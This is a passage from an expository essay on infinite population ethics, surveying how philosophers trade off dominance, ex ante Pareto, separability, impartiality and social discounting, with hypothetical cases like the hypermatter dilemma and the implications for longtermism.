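Wilkinson argues that this gets the relation between outcomes and prospects backwards. Suppose the source starts with cohort 1. That person's gain exactly cancels the combined losses of cohorts 2 and 3, so an outcome in which all three cohorts stay at zero would be just as good. If we replace every other outcome in the same way, cancelling all the gains against later losses, each new outcome is as good as the old one and has the same probability. But nobody can gain anything in the new outcomes, so the same approach favours leaving the energy source alone.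 The value of a prospect would then depend on something besides how good its outcomes are and how likely each one is.

A supporter can accept this and reply that it also matters how the chances are spread among people. Wilkinson admits that some will find it harder to make everyone's prospects worse than to give up dominance. In Russell's comparison of theories, giving up dominance also lets us keep both ex ante Pareto and separability. Hong and Russell still reject giving up dominance, because they think a ranking of prospects that goes wrong when we know which will turn out better is "just changing the subject".

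### Ignoring far-fetched possibilities

People can also keep giving everyone equal weight if they change how they value each person's risks, but they must then give up stochastic compensation. Some philosophers do this by ignoring states that are too far from how things actually are, or too abnormal, while still counting other states that are equally improbable. Ignoring every improbable state wouldn't work, because any state is improbable if we describe it in enough detail, and together such states cover everything that could happen.

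In Two Teams, a long run of tails might be too abnormal to count. Suppose we ignore every state in which the first heads comes after toss 20. One Team Wins offers people in cohort 20 a cake on toss 20, while Both Teams Can Win offers them one on toss 21, which we are ignoring. One Team Wins is therefore better for them and no worse for anyone else. Ex ante Pareto no longer implies that the games are equally good, so it no longer conflicts with dominance.

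Hong and Russell test this idea with a game called Even Better. It is the same as Both Teams Can Win if heads comes up by toss 20. Otherwise, everyone gets a hundred cakes. Namaan, a man in cohort 20, has about a one-in-two-million chance of a single cake in One Team Wins, and about a one-in-a-million chance of a hundred cakes in Even Better. But the hundred cakes come only in states we are ignoring, so One Team Wins still counts as better for him. The proposal saves ex ante Pareto only by changing what counts as good for people, and it is hard to believe that Namaan is better off with half the chance of a much smaller prize.

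### Giving up ex ante Pareto

The remaining option is to reject ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for everyone. One possible reason is that people matter only as places where welfare occurs. Ex ante Pareto requires us to identify the same person in different possible futures, and Hong and Russell note that this may be hard to do and may have no moral importance. If only the pattern of good and bad experiences matters, it is irrelevant that each guest in Two Teams has the same chance in both games. The same idea supports Hamkins and Montero's claim that raising everyone by one level can leave an infinite population no better off. This view therefore solves several puzzles, but it implies that even when there is no risk, an outcome can be better for every person without being better overall.

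On a less drastic view, an outcome that is better for everyone is better overall, but people's chances don't matter in themselves. Wilkinson's own theory, which is of this kind, adds up the differences from a baseline within each outcome and then weights each sum by its probability. Suppose a gamble gives an even chance that three people gain one unit each or two people lose one unit each, while infinitely many others stay as they are. The sums are +3 and −2, so the expected difference is +1/2 and the gamble is worth taking. With the energy source, every sum is infinitely negative, so it is better not to use it.

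The drawback is that a prospect that exposes everyone to some risk of harm can be worse than one that exposes everyone to a *larger* risk of the same harm. Hong and Russell find it unsettling that we would have to ask when reducing people's risks makes things better and when it makes them worse. For theories like Wilkinson's, part of the answer is reassuring, because reducing risks can make things worse only when the expected number of victims is infinite, as in the hypermatter case.

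Russell's comparison of theories shows that any view keeping both impartiality and dominance must also give up separability and accept Pascal's Principle. It must give up separability because the case with a separate cache of hypermatter on each planet produces a contradiction without using ex ante Pareto. Wilkinson's method helps to show why such a view must accept Pascal's Principle. If an endless utopia contains infinitely more welfare than the baseline, multiplying the difference by one in a trillion trillion still leaves an infinite amount, which outweighs any finite gain. Giving up dominance instead would save separability, but Russell thinks this would not help with Pascal's Principle.

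### Saving part of separability

People who keep dominance may still be able to keep a limited form of separability. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson restricts separability to cases where distant events are statistically independent of our options. The restricted principle does not apply to the two planets, whose fates were linked, but it covers most ordinary choices. What happened in ancient Egypt, for example, is typically uncorrelated with the effects of what we do today.

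Wilkinson thinks this is more useful than Simple Separability, which covers only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. In a St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. Perhaps a reasonable person should give some tiny probability to Queen Nefertiti having played one. If so, Simple Separability would no longer guarantee that her luck is irrelevant to our choices.

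Any such limit needs a justification that does not also support the full principle. Wilkinson asks us to suppose that we know how things turned out far away. Whatever we learned, we would face the same two options as before, with the same amount of value added to both. If one option is better in every such case, it should also be better when we don't know what happened far away. This reasoning fails when distant events are correlated with our options, because learning about those events would change the probabilities of the options' outcomes.

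He deliberately avoids the more general principle that an option is better if it is better given every possible answer to some question. Suppose there are two separate St Petersburg games, each worth more than any finite prize. Whatever the first game pays is finite, so the second game looks better once we know the result. The general principle would then make the second game better than the first, although both offer the same chances of the same prizes. Wilkinson's version does not apply, since each possible result gives a different comparison.

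Wilkinson believes that his limited principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, though he doesn't prove it. Together, the two still imply fanaticism. With enough independent uncertainty about the rest of the world, an option with a higher expected value will stochastically dominate one with a lower expected value, and the limited principle then lets us rank the options the same way without that uncertainty. This leads to almost all the verdicts of expected value theory. Wilkinson counts the result as a good argument for fanaticism, but it also rules out combining dominance and separability with caution about risk, as some people had hoped to do.

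### Limiting the principles' scope

All these conflicts involve infinity in some way, so another response is to keep the principles but limit where they apply. One suggestion is that infinity is impossible. Russell remarked that this would be a striking piece of armchair physics, since cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously. Even if an infinite future were ruled out, the conflicts would remain unless there were also a maximum population that the world had no chance of exceeding.

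Alternatively, the principles might fail in infinite cases. Russell had some sympathy with this idea, although it would mean that none of them is a truly general moral principle. His work on stochastic dominance suggests a less sweeping response. He gives counterexamples to the usual wording of stochastic dominance but argues that the idea behind it is sound, so a failure in infinite cases may only show that a principle needs better wording.

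Goodsell considers a more precise limit, *Finite Anteriority*, which restricts Anteriority to finitely many possible people. It avoids his main paradox and still covers most of the classic problems about population. But Goodsell warns that any argument for it must not also support the unrestricted principle. The natural argument is that if two prospects offer every possible person the same chances, nothing about people's welfare could make one prospect better than the other. This argument seems just as convincing when there are infinitely many possible people.

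The restriction would also exclude many choices about the distant future, because we know of no upper limit on the future population. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence in real decisions plausibly supports probabilities for which standard expected value theory cannot rank our options, though a strong enough extension of the theory could.

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk offers a way to limit the principles without choosing arbitrarily between them. His argument begins with a captain who can either save one person on a small island for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving four people on a large one. Suppose the captain doesn't know who is where, and each of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading for the small island gives each person a 1/5 chance of rescue, while heading for the large one gives each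 a 4/15 chance, so the large island is the better choice. Since it doesn't matter who is where, the large island is also better when the captain knows.

The argument works however small the chance of reaching the large island, as long as enough people are on it, so it supports fanaticism about rescues. Its premises closely resemble Impartiality, ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance, and they contradict one another once there are infinitely many possible people. Kowalczyk replies that our concept of betterness does not settle which premise we should limit.

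He compares this with Galileo's puzzle about whether there are fewer square numbers than whole numbers. There seem to be fewer, because the squares are only some of the whole numbers, but there also seem to be equally many, because we can pair every whole number with its own square. These two tests never conflict for finite collections, and we could extend "fewer" to infinite ones using either test. Similarly, one extension of "better" could give priority to people's chances and another to final outcomes. Both extensions support fanaticism in finite rescues, so Kowalczyk concludes that fanaticism is true in those cases whichever we choose.

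One objection is that this makes some moral disputes about infinite cases merely verbal. Kowalczyk sympathises, but replies that questions involving only finitely many possible people would still be real. The hypermatter case involves infinitely many, so if he is right, there may be no fact about whether Dominic or Parvati gives the better advice, even though the decision affects who will suffer.

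## Giving up equal weight, and what becomes of longtermism

Dominic's advice about the hypermatter depends on counting every sufferer equally, whenever they live. If people who live later count for less, he can agree with Parvati that burying it is better. *Social discounting* gives less weight to the welfare of people who are further away, usually in time, so that the weights add up to a finite total. Economists routinely discount the future in cost-benefit analysis.

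### What unequal weights achieve

We have good reason to discount some things. A sandwich does more for a hungry person than for someone who already has several, so if people will be richer in the future, a sandwich is worth more now than later. Distant effects are also less certain, but Russell points out that probabilities already account for this, so discounting the effects as well counts the uncertainty twice. Social discounting applies to welfare itself, so that a year of pain counts for less because it comes later, even if it is certain to happen and the sufferer is no richer than we are.

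Suppose the weights of everyone on the two planets add up to 1, with half going to cohort 1, a quarter to cohort 2, an eighth to cohort 3 and so on. Each cohort's expected weighted harm is its weight multiplied by its risk of suffering.

| Cohort | Weight | Harm if they leave it | Harm if they bury it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/18 | 1/24 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/54 | 1/72 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/162 | 1/216 |
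| All cohorts | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

Burying is also better for any other weights with a finite total. Let *L* be the expected weighted harm of leaving the hypermatter, and *w* be cohort 1's total weight. Burying removes cohort 1's share, which is *w*/3, and cuts the rest by a quarter, so the remaining harm is ¾(*L* − *w*/3). As long as cohort 1 has some weight, burying cuts the harm by more than a quarter. The finite total matters because it makes *L* finite, whereas an infinite harm would still be infinite after being cut by a quarter.

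Dominic can reach the same conclusion by comparing the options state by state. No matter when the hypermatter decays, both options harm the same number of people, but burying it harms people who live later. If later lives count for less and the two planets count equally, burying it has the better outcome in every state.

The other principles also hold, for a similar reason. Hong and Russell measure each person's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, multiply it by that person's weight and add up the results. No outcome can be worth more than the total weight, so every prospect has a finite expected value, equal to the weighted sum of everyone's expected welfare. Improving everyone's expected welfare raises this sum, as ex ante Pareto requires. Improving the outcome in every state also raises it, as statewise dominance requires. People whose prospects are the same under both options add the same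 amount to each, so they don't affect the comparison, as separability requires.

Under social discounting, even an endless utopia has finite value. A small enough chance of one is therefore worth less than a long utopia that is certain, so Pascal's Principle fails. In Russell's comparison of theories, social discounting's only drawback is that it gives up impartiality.

### The charge of unfairness

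Giving up equal weight is a large concession. Russell calculates that, at a discount rate of 1% a year, a harm to 99 people today is as bad as the same harm to 100 people next year, and worse than the same harm to 2 million people in a thousand years or 40 billion in two thousand years. At that rate, a harm today counts about one 500-millionth as much as the same harm in Cleopatra's time. In Parfit's example, Cleopatra's second helping of dessert leads to a young adult's death from cancer at twenty-one. At that discount rate, she should have the dessert unless the death is more than 500 million times as bad as missing it.

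Russell first replies that the rate could be minute, such as 0.0000001% a year. A harm would then lose only about 0.0002% of its weight over two thousand years, far too little to justify the cancer, and would take nearly 700 million years to lose half. But discounting would still excuse the harm over long enough periods. If the early death is a million times as bad as missing the dessert, the dessert outweighs it once the two are about 14 billion years apart.

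Even a minute discount rate also gives people unequal weights. If the weights have a finite total, only finitely many people can count for as much as any given person. Hong and Russell go further, concluding that any benefit to one person, however small, outweighs the best possible lives for some infinite group of others, a result they call "rather scandalous". Suppose Ann's weight is 1/2, the next person's is 1/4, the next person's is 1/8 and so on. Raising Ann's welfare by a thousandth of the scale is worth 0.0005. Everyone from the twelfth person on has a combined weight of 1/2,048, so raising all of them from the bottom of the scale to the top is worth slightly less. With a lower rate, the infinite group would start further down the sequence, but there would still be one.

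A yearly discount rate may not produce a finite total. If the universe contains infinitely many people now, discounting by time leaves all of them with full weight, so their weights would also have to shrink with distance in space. Goodman and Lederman raise a similar problem for rankings that depend on the order of generations, since the members of a single infinite generation have no natural order.

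Russell's second reply is that there may be no precise fact about which weights are correct. There could be many candidate sets of weights, none of them definitely wrong, and an option would be definitely better if it were better on all of them. The candidates could also be symmetric between people, so that you count for much more than someone in the distant future on some and much less on others, and neither of you definitely matters more. Burying the hypermatter would still be definitely better, because every set of weights with a finite total favours it.

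But full symmetry weakens the answer to Pascal. Suppose that for every future date, some candidate gives the most weight to people who live around then. Some candidates then give nearly all the weight to people who live after the sure utopia has ended, and on those candidates a tiny chance of an endless utopia is better. So the sure utopia is no longer definitely better. Excluding those candidates would make it definitely better again, but people in the very distant future would then definitely matter less than we do.

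Both replies concern how much less later people count and how definite that difference is, but neither identifies anything about a later life that could make it matter less.

### Refusing to compare

Equal weight can also fail without anyone mattering less, if giving a benefit to Ann instead of Bob is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. The simplest theory of this kind is the *pure Paretian view*, on which one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for every person. When there is risk, the view applies the same test to each person's expected welfare.

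This view is consistent with ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance. It is also permutation-invariant, since it gives nobody special treatment. Burying the hypermatter is better because it lowers everyone's risk. Dominic's argument fails because different people suffer under the two options, which makes the outcomes incomparable in every state.

But the view makes almost everything else incomparable too. Hong and Russell give the example of muddying your shoes to save a drowning child. You are slightly worse off, so on this view the rescue doesn't make the world better. Goodman and Lederman note that the view doesn't even rank a benefit to a large number of people above the same benefit to one other person.

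The pure Paretian view also has the odd consequence that one prospect can be better than another without having a better outcome in any state. Suppose one prospect gives Ann 6 units of welfare if a coin lands heads and gives Bob 6 if it lands tails. Another gives Bob 5 units on heads and Ann 5 on tails. The first prospect is better for both people, since each expects 3 units instead of 2.5, so on this view it is better overall. Yet however the coin lands, one of them does better under the first prospect and the other does better under the second, so the first prospect's outcome is not better in either case.

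A less extreme view might allow some losses to be outweighed, but Hong and Russell show that a permutation-invariant view has little room for this if it rejects interpersonal compensation. Suppose that in each outcome finitely many people get a cake and everyone else gets nothing. If interpersonal compensation fails here, there is some group, say of six people, whose cakes no number of cakes for others could outweigh. By permutation invariance, the same is true of *any* six people. So if six people lose their cakes, the new outcome is never at least as good as the old one, even if a billion others get cakes instead.

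On the pure Paretian view, a loss to just one person is enough. A higher threshold is possible, but it is hard to see why gains to others could make up for five people's losses but never for six people's.

Permutation invariance alone therefore doesn't produce the conflict between Pareto and dominance. The conflict also requires trade-offs between people, which Russell's Impartiality principle guarantees.

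Goodman and Lederman show how many comparisons a permutation-invariant ranking can make. They study a ranking that adds up each person's difference between two outcomes. The first outcome is at least as good as the second if the sum is at least zero, possibly infinite, whatever order we add in. If a thousand people each gain 1 unit and one person loses 10, the sum is +990, so the change is an improvement. If infinitely many people each gain 1 unit and infinitely many others each lose 1, the sum depends on the order, so the outcomes are incomparable.

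They prove that when there are only two levels of welfare, if any ranking that satisfies both permutation invariance and Pareto makes one outcome at least as good as another, the sum ranking does too. (Pareto here says that an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses.) Anyone who accepts the two principles must therefore accept the incomparability that the sum ranking leaves.

The result extends to outcomes with any finite number of welfare levels if we add a blending principle. Under this principle, if one outcome is at least as good as another, it remains so when we average each with the same third outcome, person by person and in the same proportions. For example, suppose an outcome with Ann and Bob both at welfare level 1 were at least as good as one with Ann at 3 and Bob at 0. By permutation invariance, it would also be at least as good as one with Ann at 0 and Bob at 3. Blending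 the two comparisons equally would make both people at 1 at least as good as both at 1.5, which contradicts Pareto. The blending principle thus makes total welfare decisive, so egalitarians will reject it.

The proof does not cover outcomes with infinitely many levels. Suppose that in one outcome everyone in an infinite group is at 1, and in a second outcome the members of another infinite group are at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with everyone else at 0 in each case. The sum ranking leaves these outcomes incomparable, but Goodman and Lederman construct a ranking that satisfies all three principles and ranks the first outcome higher.

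Comparing more outcomes brings back the original conflict. In each state of the hypermatter case, the sum ranking counts the outcomes as equally bad, since the same finite number of people suffer either way. Anyone who uses this ranking must therefore choose between Dominic's principle and Parvati's.

### Better from whose point of view?

Social discounting raises the question of who should get the most weight. Jacob Nebel's *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* suggests that there may be no single answer for everyone. Its subject is beneficence, the part of morality about promoting people's well-being. Philosophers commonly think that beneficence gives everyone the same aim and favours no one. Nebel works in Harsanyi's tradition, which bases what is good overall on what is good for individuals. He argues that a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely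 many people must care about some of them more than others. He concludes that on this approach value must be fundamentally *agent-relative*, so that what is better relative to one person may not be better relative to another.

The hypermatter case helps show why it is hard to care about everyone equally while also wanting what is best for each person. Burying the hypermatter lowers every inhabitant's risk, so someone who wants what is best for each of them has a reason to bury it. But someone who cares about them all equally knows in advance that burying it will not produce an outcome they prefer. This conflict goes away for someone who cares about some inhabitants more than others.

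If the same unequal weights applied to everyone, some people would simply matter more than others, and it is hard to see what could single them out. Agent-relative weights avoid this problem. We could give more weight to people near us, and people a billion years from now could do the same for people near them, without either group making a mistake.

If people give up equal weight, they can each do what they judge better and all end up with less of what they want. Suppose two distant planets can each produce either 2 units of benefit for their own people or 3 for the other planet's. If each planet's inhabitants give their own people double weight, they value 2 units at home at 4 and 3 units sent away at 3. So both keep the benefit at home, and each planet gets 2 units when it could have had 3.

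Russell considers a more sweeping possibility, that nothing is better or worse from an impersonal standpoint, only from yours or mine. He calls this an especially deep way of rejecting impartiality, because the principle would have nothing to be true of. Nebel's conclusion also makes value depend on the agent, but he reaches it from a problem about infinitely many people. A general doubt about impersonal value would apply even to a case with two people and one dose of medicine.

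Russell also mentions a narrower doubt, that perhaps we can compare outcomes impersonally, and compare risks from a particular person's standpoint, but can't do both at once. Dominic could then still say that equally many people will suffer, and Parvati that everyone's risk will fall. Neither could say which option is better overall, so they would no longer disagree, but the inhabitants would have no guidance on what to do.

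### What happens to longtermism

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley base their argument partly on the claim that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. Social discounting contradicts this claim, but whether it also undermines longtermism depends on the discount rate.

The next table applies three rates to Russell's choice between a utopia certain to last a trillion trillion years and a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of an endless one. It assumes that population and welfare per person stay constant and that a mediocre future is worth nothing. The last two columns give each option's value in years of utopia at today's weight.

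| Yearly rate | Share of the future's weight in the first 1,000 years | Sure utopia | Chance of endless utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.99% | 100 years | 10⁻²² years |
| 1 in a billion | About one millionth | 1 billion years | 10⁻¹⁵ years |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | About 10⁻⁹⁷ | 10²⁴ years | 10⁷⁶ years |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, hardly anything after the next thousand years matters, so longtermism fails. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, likewise say that discounting at a constant rate makes the case for longtermism much weaker. At a rate of one in a billion a year, the next thousand years make up only a millionth of the total, and Greaves and MacAskill can still treat near-term effects as tiebreakers. The sure utopia also easily beats the long shot, which is worth about thirty nanoseconds of utopia.

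But a rate can also be too small to help much against Pascal. In this example, the long shot is better at any rate below about one in 10⁴⁸. At one in 10¹⁰⁰, Pascal's Principle is still false, since a sure utopia of more than about 10⁷⁶ years would be better than the long shot, but this won't satisfy someone who thinks a trillion trillion years should be enough.

Russell grants that longtermism would probably still hold if the rate were very low. But its supporters would need different arguments, because they could no longer assume that time makes no difference. They would have to explain why the correct rate is closer to one in a billion than to 1%. If neither rate were definitely wrong, there might be no definite answer about whether longtermism is true.

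People who keep impartiality must instead deal with Bostrom's worry that nothing anyone does matters in an infinite world. That worry applies to the theories that most naturally support longtermism, but Tarsney and Wilkinson think there are reasonable prospects for extending those theories to infinite cases. They argue that on many such extensions, if we can affect only a finite, bounded part of the universe, we can ignore the rest.

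Ignoring what we cannot affect relies on a form of separability. The contradiction between Alderaan and Bespin depends on there being no upper limit to the number of sufferers, so a firm limit on what we can affect would rule it out. The disagreement with Russell is therefore partly about whether we can be certain of any such limit. If there is some chance that people will one day create an endless series of pocket universes, there may be no limit to what we can affect.

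Pascal's Principle then threatens to take longtermism's own argument too far. Russell observes that for someone who accepts the principle, everything finite is a tiebreaker, not just near-term effects. Even a flourishing civilisation that lasts for millions of years matters only if the chances of infinite goods and evils are exactly equal.

Russell's example is a donation for malaria bed nets. A longtermist will say its value depends on difficult questions about long-run economic growth and population. Someone who accepts Pascal's Principle has to ask instead whether the nets make it more likely that people's souls will be saved, or that their descendants will reach pocket universes. Russell cannot imagine how anyone would work out those probabilities. Calling them equal is not a stable solution either, because the slightest further evidence would break the tie, perhaps in a direction we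 could not predict.

A longtermist might reply that preventing human extinction is still a good bet, because people have to survive to create new universes. But survival could also lead to endless suffering, and an afterlife might not depend on humanity's survival. Being willing to pursue infinite value doesn't settle how to compare these possibilities. Russell thinks coherent comparisons between infinite goods exist but are extremely hard to make. Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* (2022) similarly says the main difficulty is how to value different infinite outcomes, and especially gambles between them.

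Philosophers call this kind of ignorance about the overall effects of our actions *cluelessness*. With ordinary cluelessness, we can hope that better estimates of the largest finite effects will bring us closer to the right answer. Russell argues that under Pascal's Principle we have no reason to expect this, because even enormous finite effects are no guide to the infinite ones that outweigh them. A discount rate of one in a billion would remove this obstacle, and a tiny chance of an endless future could no longer outweigh every life the nets save. The donor would still have to think about growth and population over the next billion years.
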